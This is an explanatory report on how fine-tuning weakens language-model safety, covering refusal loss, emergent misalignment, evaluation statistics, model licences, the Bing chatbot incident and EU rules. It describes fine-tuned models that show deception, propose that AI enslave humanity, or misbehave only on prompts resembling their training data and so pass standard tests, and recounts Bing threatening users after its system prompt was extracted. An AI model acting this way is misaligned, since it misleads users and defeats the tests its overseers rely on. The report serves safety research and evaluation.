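Fine-tuned models often refuse fewer harmful requests than their originals. The drop varies so much with the model and the training data that nobody can reliably predict it, and some derivatives become safer. People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards on purpose, but a loss of safety is harder to explain when nobody meant any harm.

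### How harmless data can undo refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using example prompts and the answers the trainer wants. For each example, the software works out how a slight change to each weight would affect the probability of the wanted answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After enough examples, the model's answers become more like those in the examples.

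Many of the weights that help a model refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, also help it answer harmless ones, such as how to make soup. If every example in the fine-tuning data is a request followed by a helpful answer, each training step makes helpful answers a little more likely, and no example trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. The original model answered 6.2 per cent of a set of harmful requests and the derivative 75.4 per cent. The researchers also gave another copy 256 extra examples of refusals, which cut its rate to zero, but the same kind of fine-tuning then raised it to 85.7 per cent.

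In these tests, training could change every weight. To save money, many firms instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. With LoRA, 100 examples left Llama's rate at 2.4 per cent, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8 per cent. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached only 9.1 per cent after the same training.

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. A firm that checked the derivative's quality would probably have noticed a problem. After LoRA with 5,000 examples, the score was still 65.3 per cent, so the firm could easily have missed the lost refusals.

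### Competing explanations

Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. When they examined the model's intermediate calculations, they found that the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying grew faster and ended up stronger.

They also copied the final layer's output from the safe version into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This is unsurprising, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next word. The refusals also returned easily, which is better evidence. After the model had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. The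 model could hardly have relearned everything it knew about harmful requests from ten examples.

An older explanation is that a few examples in a harmless dataset push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training, so a trainer could avoid the damage by removing them. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. With one method of picking them, the derivative answered 52.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 per cent for random examples. With another method, on the copy with the most safety training, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. Choosing examples can therefore reduce the damage, but conflicting examples are not its only cause.

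Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task should affect its safety at all. Training could move a model's billions of weights in billions of directions, and only a few of those directions seem to matter much for safety, so a change in a random direction should almost always miss them.

Their answer is that training starts in a harmless direction and then bends. The first steps of, say, maths training barely touch the sensitive directions. But the best direction for learning maths changes as the weights move, and it can turn towards the sensitive ones. The effect resembles steady acceleration, so the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of the training time, *t*. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance:

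distance ≈ γ*t*², so loss ≈ λ × distance² ≈ λγ²*t*⁴

Here γ measures how strongly the path bends, and λ measures how sharply safety falls off in the sensitive directions (constant factors are left out). Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, which could explain why a model seems fine for a while and then fails suddenly.

The proof covers only early training, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. It also assumes that the original model meets its developer's safety goals perfectly, although Springer and colleagues argue that weaker assumptions would be enough. The damage does not keep growing at that rate, since with full fine-tuning, Guo's Llama model answered slightly fewer harmful requests after 5,000 examples than after 100.

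In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found evidence that safety does not have a few directions of its own that a trainer could block while letting the rest of the model learn. They fine-tuned models on four parts maths to one part harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. The models became less harmful but also lost maths ability, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as well. The result held across five models from the Llama and Qwen families. Some directions may still be sensitive, but safety appears to share them with everything else the model learns.

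The content of the training data also matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions in two datasets but replaced the human answers with answers from the model they were about to train. Training the model on its own answers did far less damage to its safety, so the mechanics of fine-tuning cannot be the main cause. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, examine how closely the new data resemble the data the developer used for safety training.

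Several of these explanations could be true together, since they mostly describe different parts of one process. The best-supported claim is that refusals are easy to override but the ability to refuse often remains in the model, as several of Guo's experiments suggest. The evidence for any particular geometry is weaker, and none of the theories yet lets a firm calculate from its own dataset how much safety it will lose.

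### How much do derivatives lose?

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) is the broadest survey, covering 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives and models the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The changes in safety were large and inconsistent. A derivative often did better than its original on one safety test and worse on another, so the choice of test could determine whether it seemed safer or more dangerous.

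Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, held the method constant to make the comparison cleaner. They took four models and up to five kinds of harmless data, trained with LoRA for a single pass through the data, and averaged the refusal rates on seven tests. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Model | Original's refusal rate (%) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
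|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 derivatives scored below their originals. Each figure comes from one training run, so Qwen's drop of 0.3 points after training on code means little, but most of the other drops are too large to dismiss. The type of training data is a poor predictor of the size of the drop, since training on code barely affected Qwen's score but sharply lowered the smaller Llama's.

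An average can also hide large differences between tests. The medical derivative of the larger Llama refused 79.5 per cent of requests in one test and 22.1 per cent in another.

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. Its refusals on general safety tests fell by only four points, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on prompts that invited it to break fair-lending principles, refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to none, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. These percentages would fit a test of only 24 prompts, in which case the number of refusals fell by only two. The rise in biased answers is harder to attribute to chance. The original model also did badly on these prompts, so its good general score would have misled a bank even before fine-tuning.

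Fine-tuning also affects safety unevenly in medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical derivatives with their originals and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictory information and whether it treated demographic groups alike. A count of refusals would not detect these declines.

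Most of the models in these experiments have about eight billion weights or fewer. Firms often fine-tune models of that size, so the results matter in practice, but they are weaker evidence about the largest models. Customers can also fine-tune some private models through the developer's service, without holding the weights. Stanford HAI, summarising early tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and one other model, argues that this kind of access brings the risks of private models much closer to those of open ones.

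### Is the damage partly an illusion?

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model judge them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that such judges can make serious errors. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets and asked the resulting models 1,840 harmful questions. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions, and models fine-tuned on it learned to reply with a single letter, which they often did for harmful questions too.

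Qwen3 4B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent after training on ARC, but much of that rise may be measurement error. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many replies of "C" as unsafe, though such a reply helps nobody commit a crime. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns of the same problem with other ways of altering a model, and adds a second judge that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request.

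Measured safety depended on the choice of test, even when the models' answers made sense. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than its original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. For the smallest Llama model, the harmfulness score often went down during training while the share of requests the model complied with went up.

Fraser and colleagues, a largely overlapping group of Canadian government researchers, had already tested whether the measurements were repeatable. They made 150 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from two original models and tested them on 440 harmful requests. When they changed only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples, models from one set-up answered between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests. Scores also varied when they retested the same checkpoint on the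 same requests.

So a reported change of a few points, from one run and one judge, deserves little trust. But bad measurement can't explain the whole problem. In Fraser's main experiments, both models became substantially more willing to answer harmful requests with every dataset and seed. The training data there contained ordinary written answers, which makes one-letter replies unlikely. A separate tool also rated the fine-tuned Mistral model's hate-speech answers as more toxic than the original's. In Seth's results, the steepest falls mostly followed training on code or general instructions, while maths training, which would be more likely to teach a rigid answer format, had little effect.

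Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety, and rewriting safety tests to suit the derivative's format. A test that expects paragraphs does not show whether a model that can reply only with letters is safe or dangerous.

### When narrow training spreads

Bad advice or careless code in a company's fine-tuning data can affect much more than the task the model is trained for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the derivative produced insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while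 the original gave none. Asked for philosophical reflections, the derivative proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

They call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals because the model behaves badly without being asked to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the problem isn't confined to code, and that training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had a similar effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for a firm that relies on reviewers to spot bad examples. Larger models are vulnerable too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

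These datasets were bad throughout, and a real company's data would usually be much better. Later work also suggests that the effect is less regular than it first appeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that their susceptibility varied widely, with no clear link to size. Deception increased fairly consistently, but two models that misbehaved equally often could do so in quite different ways. All eight models also became less coherent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal response to a question could help predict how badly the derivative would answer it.

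*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to details of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a model almost at once, but most of that effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This makes emergent misalignment look less like a lasting change of character, although the difference matters little to a customer who gets the bad answers.

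A remedy can also hide the fault, which is a more serious problem for testers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training on good behaviour afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. All three could produce models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. For example, a derivative trained on flawed code might answer general questions well but misbehave when a question looks like a programming task. Anyone testing a derivative should therefore include prompts that resemble its training data, even if the original's evaluation had none.

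### Derivatives that become safer

Fine-tuning can also improve safety. In Vishnubhotla's tests, maths training cut Qwen3 4B's rate of harmful answers from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. This may be partly because the model started out much worse than the others, whose rates were between 5 and 10 per cent, and so had more room to improve. For most of the models, harmful answers increased during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, and the researchers don't know why.

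A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement. One of Seth and colleagues' repair methods raised the smaller Llama's code derivative's refusal rate on harmful requests from 13.6 to 99.1 per cent, well above the original's 78.1. But a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. Seth and colleagues therefore count refusals of harmless requests separately. They also test whether the model can still do its job, and another repair method left a model unable to solve any maths problems.

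Firms can try to limit the damage before, during or after training. Beforehand, they can choose their examples carefully. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects the examples that help most with the new task while keeping the model's answers to a set of reference prompts close to the original's. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when two models give every possible answer the same probability. The average probability of the answers a firm considers unacceptable can rise by at most √(*D*/2) on the reference prompts. To guarantee a rise of no more than one percentage point, *D* must be at most 0.0002.

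That guarantee is real but strict, and it applies only to prompts like those in the reference set. In practice, Jung and colleagues use an approximation of *D* and find a suitable limit by experiment. Their method reduced unwanted changes in all four settings they tried, including medical questions and programming.

A firm can restrict how the weights change during training. SafeLoRA, for example, keeps LoRA's changes closer to the direction of the original safety training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made both Llama models safer in most cases but usually less accurate. On science questions, the safest version of the smaller model scored 46.3 per cent, against 55.4 with ordinary LoRA. This is roughly what one would expect from Ponkshe's results. With Qwen3 4B and maths, though, SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026)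 describes a method that constrains the model's internal activity as well as its weights.

After fine-tuning, a firm can add safety examples or edit the weights directly, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes. These repairs are often cheap, but the firm has to test them against the risks of its own business. After repair, Seth's credit model refused 97.5 per cent of generally harmful requests, more than the original had, but it still cited protected characteristics in 83.3 per cent of its fair-lending answers, compared with 66.7 per cent for the original.

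### Abilities the original did not have

A derivative can refuse as often as its original and still be more dangerous, because fine-tuning is meant to add ability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,500 science questions, and its score on a set of similar questions rose from 48.1 to 74.1 per cent. Some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format, but a firm that trains a model on specialised material expects it to learn the subject as well.

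Suppose a developer correctly finds that its model gives little useful help with dangerous biology, and a drug company then fine-tunes the model on years of its own laboratory records. The derivative may have learned information that was in no public source, and testing whether it refuses requests would not reveal this. The original evaluation is more useful if the evaluators also fine-tuned the model on relevant material to see how much it could learn, but they could not have used the drug company's records, so somebody still has to test how much the derivative can help with dangerous biology.

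### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a bank puts the same 500 harmful prompts to an original model and its derivative. The original refuses 97 per cent and the derivative 94 per cent. The number of harmful answers has doubled, from 15 to 30, although the refusal rate has fallen by only three percentage points.

If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

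√[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 500] = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so the true drop is probably between 0.4 and 5.6 points. The derivative seems to be worse, but the bank can't tell whether the difference is slight or considerable.

Because both models received the same prompts, the bank can get a narrower interval by counting the prompts on which they disagreed. If the derivative answered 20 prompts that the original refused, and refused five that the original answered, the interval is 1.1 to 4.9 points.

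With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the simple interval would run from a gain of 2.7 points to a drop of 8.7. The test would be too small to show whether the derivative was as safe as the original. But because the interval includes zero, a careless tester might report "no significant difference" and conclude that it was.

To show that the derivative is no worse, the bank must decide in advance the largest drop it would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. With 500 prompts, the interval reaches 5.6 points, so the derivative would fail if the limit were three points or even five.

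The number of prompts the bank needs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*m* − *d*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true refusal rates of the two models, *m* is the margin and *d* is the true drop. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives a 95 per cent interval and an 80 per cent chance that a good enough derivative will pass. If both models really refuse 97 per cent and the margin is two points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0582 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

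| Largest acceptable drop | Prompts needed if the derivative is equally safe | Prompts needed if it is really 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 510 | about 1,320 |
| 2 points | about 1,140 | about 5,300 |
| 1 point | about 4,570 | no number is enough |

Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces the number of prompts needed. If two equally safe models disagree on only 3 per cent of the prompts, the bank needs about 590 for a two-point margin instead of 1,140. The prompts have to differ in substance, since the bank learns little more from ten rewordings of one request than from one.

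The bank can't choose the margin by formula. Even a two-point margin would let harmful answers rise from three in 100 to five, which may be tolerable for fraud tips but would not be for help with biological weapons. The bank should also set a separate margin for each kind of harm it particularly cares about, and test each with enough prompts, because a small average drop can hide a serious failure, as in Seth's credit model.

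The calculation also accounts only for chance in which prompts the bank picked. It does not correct for a judge that misclassifies gibberish as harmful, and it applies to only one set of weights. If the bank retrains the model on new data, or even on the same data with a new random seed, it has a different derivative to test.

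## What do licences and partner agreements pass on?

A bank that retrains a model has a new derivative to test, but the licence that allows the retraining probably doesn't require testing. Licences for open-weight models mostly deal with names, notices and liability. They give users wide rights to change the model and make them responsible for the results. Private agreements between developers and partners may contain more about safety, but companies rarely publish them.

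### The terms of five licences

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has unusually strict naming rules. Anyone who distributes a derivative must put "Llama" at the start of its name, display the words "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the licence. The naming rule also covers models trained only on Llama's answers, so the name shows that Llama was involved but not whether the derivative contains any of its weights. Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids deliberately removing or bypassing safety measures.

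The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, has removed its safety terms in stages. Its April 2025 licence automatically ended a user's rights if the user bypassed or weakened a safety guardrail. By October, NVIDIA (2025) allowed users to do so if they had a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their purpose. A newer agreement, NVIDIA (2026), has no guardrail clause and drops the earlier requirement to follow the company's ethics terms.

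The guardrail clause would have been hard to apply because NVIDIA did not specify whether a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests counts as a guardrail. If it does, a firm could lose its rights by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, since that often weakens refusals. The licence required no tests, so the firm might never discover that refusals had weakened. Still, the clause was stricter than Meta's rule, which covers only deliberate removal.

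Many developers now use the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*, a general software licence, for models. It requires anyone who passes on the work to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The other licences do not require people to disclose changes, but even under Apache 2.0, the notice on a changed file of weights need not explain how it was changed.

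OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a two-sentence *Usage Policy*, whose only requirement is to obey the law. Meta has also used Apache 2.0 for a newer model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The Llama naming rules therefore don't apply to that model's derivatives.

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* mostly concerns large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot had the same rule for Kimi K2 and has now added one for hosts. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. That agreement could include safety terms, or the accuracy tests that Moonshot already runs on hosts, but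 the public licence does not include its terms.

| Licence | Naming and notices | Acceptable use | Keeping safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | "Llama" first in a derivative's name, "Built with Llama" on the product | Meta's policy | Deliberate removal forbidden |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 | Notice with copies of the model, and a public credit for Cosmos models only | NVIDIA's ethics terms | Required, or a similar replacement |
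| NVIDIA, April 2026 | Licence and existing notices | No separate policy | Not required |
| Apache 2.0 with OpenAI's policy | Licence, existing notices and a mark on changed files | Obey the law | Not required |
| Kimi K3 | "Kimi K3" on very large products | Obey the law | Not required |

None of these licences requires anyone to test a derivative, and under all of them the developer provides the model "as is", without a warranty. Such disclaimers are normal for free software, and Meta can hardly vouch for a derivative it has never seen. NVIDIA also requires users to cover its costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. The 2026 agreement allows a firm to offer its customers a warranty, but only on the firm's own behalf.

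Even an unchanged copy of Llama 4 may differ from what Meta tested. In the model card, which describes the model and its test results, Meta reports that it ran all its tests on 16-bit weights, although it also supplies quantised ones. For common uses such as chatbots, it tested the model together with Llama Guard, which filtered the requests and the answers. Meta recommends such filters, but the licence doesn't require them, so a firm can comply with it and still leave out part of what Meta evaluated.

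OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is more explicit about this gap. OpenAI called it a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other companies would build the systems around the models, and it warned that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. This result covers many possible derivatives, but not those that a firm makes with better methods or private data.

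### What gets lost between generations

Derivatives can be many steps away from the evaluated model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, and drew family trees linking derivatives to their source models. The family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned models. The other 128 members came from two of those fine-tuned models. Some families on the platform were nearly 40 generations deep.

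But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that only 7 per cent of downloads were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent models and their derivatives in 320,065 cases and found that they differed in 15 per cent. If each generation independently had a 15 per cent chance of changing the licence, about 44 per cent of lines would keep the same licence through five generations.

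Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with no such bans. A new licence is not always a breach. NVIDIA, for example, lets people put their own terms on derivatives of its models. But a firm that sees "Apache 2.0" on a Gemma derivative has little reason to look for Google's restrictions.

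Large companies relabel models too. The *GLM-5.3 Flash* page in NVIDIA's online catalogue offers a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai under NVIDIA's own agreement and lists the MIT licence as "additional information".

Even more of the terms disappear when programmers put models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, the application had a permissive licence that left out restrictions in the model's licence. Licences written for AI, with limits on use, survived in only 0.4 per cent of cases.

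These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. A program that downloads Llama when it runs may not be distributing Llama, so its author can reasonably choose a permissive licence for the code. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they applied simplified rules and were not ruling on the law. But they did search the projects' licence and notice files, so a firm that reuses one of these projects could easily miss the model's terms.

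Prominent organisations, as well as hobbyists, leave out licence paperwork. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 items that such organisations had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven came with both the licence text and a copyright notice, and none of the seven came from Meta (133 items) or Google (116 items).

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was, on average, about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", probably because fine-tuning software had written them. Length is a crude measure, since a short card that links to the original's may be more useful than a long one. But although fine-tuning software can fill in the training settings, it cannot report safety results if nobody ran the tests.

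A model card passed on unchanged can also mislead. On Hugging Face, arpecious offers *Optime-30B* with Meta's card for Muse Glimmer attached. If arpecious changed the weights, Meta's results describe a different model; otherwise, only the name is new. A customer would need to compare the hashes of the two models' files to find out.

### What happened with Bing

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the best-known early case of a partner's product going wrong, but the cause is less clear than people often assume.

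OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI published an account of this work on 14 March 2023, but Microsoft had released a chatbot based on GPT-4 in its Bing search engine five weeks earlier. Early users therefore had neither the evaluation nor the model's name. Microsoft told them only that Bing used a new OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search.

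Microsoft had added web search and its own system prompt, which gave the chatbot the internal name Sydney and rules about its tone. A student soon tricked the chatbot into revealing the prompt. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

On 15 February Microsoft wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Two days later the company limited users to five turns per conversation. Although the limit made the chatbot less useful and Microsoft began to relax it within a week, it quickly reduced the problem without changing the weights.

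Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had run its own tests before the launch. A tester who stops after a few questions could easily miss a fault that appears after 15 questions, much as the officers at Plattsburg stopped firing the Lewis gun before its magazines wore out. But Microsoft could have learned of the problem from users in India, where it had been trying out a chatbot called Sydney. In November 2022 one of them complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was rude.

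OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training.

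Neither company has published enough to show whether Bing ran the same weights that OpenAI released in March. The trouble may have come from an earlier or differently trained version of the model, the system prompt, the web pages the chatbot read, or several of these. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 could not have settled the question, because the report did not cover Bing as a finished product.

### Who tested Siri and Cursor?

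In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind a new version of the voice assistant Siri. Apple would run them on its devices and private servers. The companies wrote in a joint statement that Apple had chosen Google's technology "after careful evaluation", but they were describing Apple's choice of supplier. They did not say in the statement who would test the finished Siri for safety, and they did not publish the contract.

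Apple was going to build its own models on Gemini, so Google's published evaluations cannot be assumed to apply to them. Apple also controls the product, including what Siri may do with a user's messages and apps, so it is in the best position to test the whole system. But it would need Google's help to find out whether a fault came from Gemini.

Cursor, a smaller company that makes a coding tool, had a similar arrangement and at first did not mention it. In March 2026 it launched a model called Composer 2. A user noticed "kimi" in the model's internal name, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An employee said about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model went into Kimi K2.5 and the rest into Cursor's own training.

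Some observers thought Cursor had broken the naming rule in Moonshot's licence. Moonshot replied that Cursor was using Kimi through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. That partnership may have had different terms, but outsiders couldn't check. Moonshot's later licence for Kimi K3 explicitly exempts companies from the naming rule if they use the model through one of Moonshot's certified hosting partners.

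Cursor's launch announcement gave scores for coding ability but none for safety. Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 so much further that Moonshot's tests applied only to the original model. A customer who was unaware that Cursor's model was based on Kimi would not have known to look up those tests.

### What developers and partners need from each other

A derivative's maker can avoid many of these problems by repeating the original's tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes a derivative of gpt-oss that checks content against a written policy. OpenAI ran safety evaluations on it and used the original models as the baseline. This was easier for OpenAI than it would be for most partners because OpenAI had made both the models and the tests.

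Suppose a software company builds an assistant for banks on another developer's model. To repeat the developer's safety tests, it needs the prompts, the settings, the system prompt, the filters and the method for judging answers. A published score is not enough, since a different judging method could by itself change the score. Some prompts, such as those about weapons, are too dangerous to publish, so the developer might share them under contract or run those tests itself.

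The company also needs to know how the model fails. If the developer reports that its model becomes erratic in long conversations, the company can test for that or limit their length. Public model cards give some of this information. For example, Meta discloses that it tested Llama 4's understanding of up to five images at a time and that the model officially supports 12 languages. A firm that wants to use six images or a thirteenth language knows it has to do its own testing.

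Notice of changes matters most when the partner uses the model over the internet, because the developer can replace the model behind the product. The partner needs time to test the new version before its customers get it. Downloaded weights don't change, but the developer may later discover a fault in them. None of the five licences requires the developer to warn users of such a fault. OpenAI acknowledges that once it has released weights, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies or revoke access.

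Meta is in a slightly better position to send warnings, because it asks people who download Llama 4 through Hugging Face for their full name, date of birth and organisation, and could use those records to contact them about a fault. But somebody who downloads a derivative from another user may not be in Meta's records, and the warning would then reach them only if every maker in between passed it on.

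Developers need information from their partners too. A useful incident report would include the version of the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the filters and enough of the conversation to reproduce the failure. The developer could then run the same conversation on the original model. If that model also fails, other partners probably have the same problem and need a warning. If it doesn't, the partner should look first at its own changes.

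Public terms require little sharing of information about a model's problems. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to hide known dangers of their systems from end users and asks people to report violations, bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation. OpenAI offers a form for reporting content that breaks its rules, but it receives no data from copies of gpt-oss that others run unless they choose to share it. Databricks, which hosts models from several developers, links to their licences and use policies and makes customers responsible for complying with them.

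NVIDIA's separate agreement for commercial AI products has a firmer rule. Customers must notify NVIDIA in writing if they know or suspect that somebody is using a product, or a derivative they have made from it, in breach of the agreement. This would cover a client who uses a model for a banned purpose, but not clearly a model that gives dangerous medical advice to a client who has followed the rules, although NVIDIA would need to know about that too. Licensed aircraft makers, by contrast, have to report certain failures even if nobody has broken a rule.

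Partners have reasons not to give the developer detailed reports, which may contain customers' private conversations, reveal how the product works or help someone who later sues. A contract could address some of these concerns by letting the partner remove personal details and limiting how the developer may use the rest. Apple and Google may have agreed on such terms, as may Moonshot and its largest hosts, but their customers can't check. Even a good agreement depends on the partner following it, and Microsoft began testing in India before the joint safety board had reviewed the model.

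## When may a modified model rely on an earlier evaluation?

As of early December 2026, the law seldom requires anyone to test a derivative if neither the licence nor the contract does. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have put most safety duties on the firms that train the largest models, and a firm that fine-tunes one of those models usually has no duty to repeat the safety tests. The European Union has gone furthest in defining when a change to a model matters, and it has a formal way for one model to rely on another's evaluation.

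### The EU's one-third line

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, which firms can build into many products. The provider of a general-purpose model is, roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Every provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the number of basic calculations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

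The Act does not specify when a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

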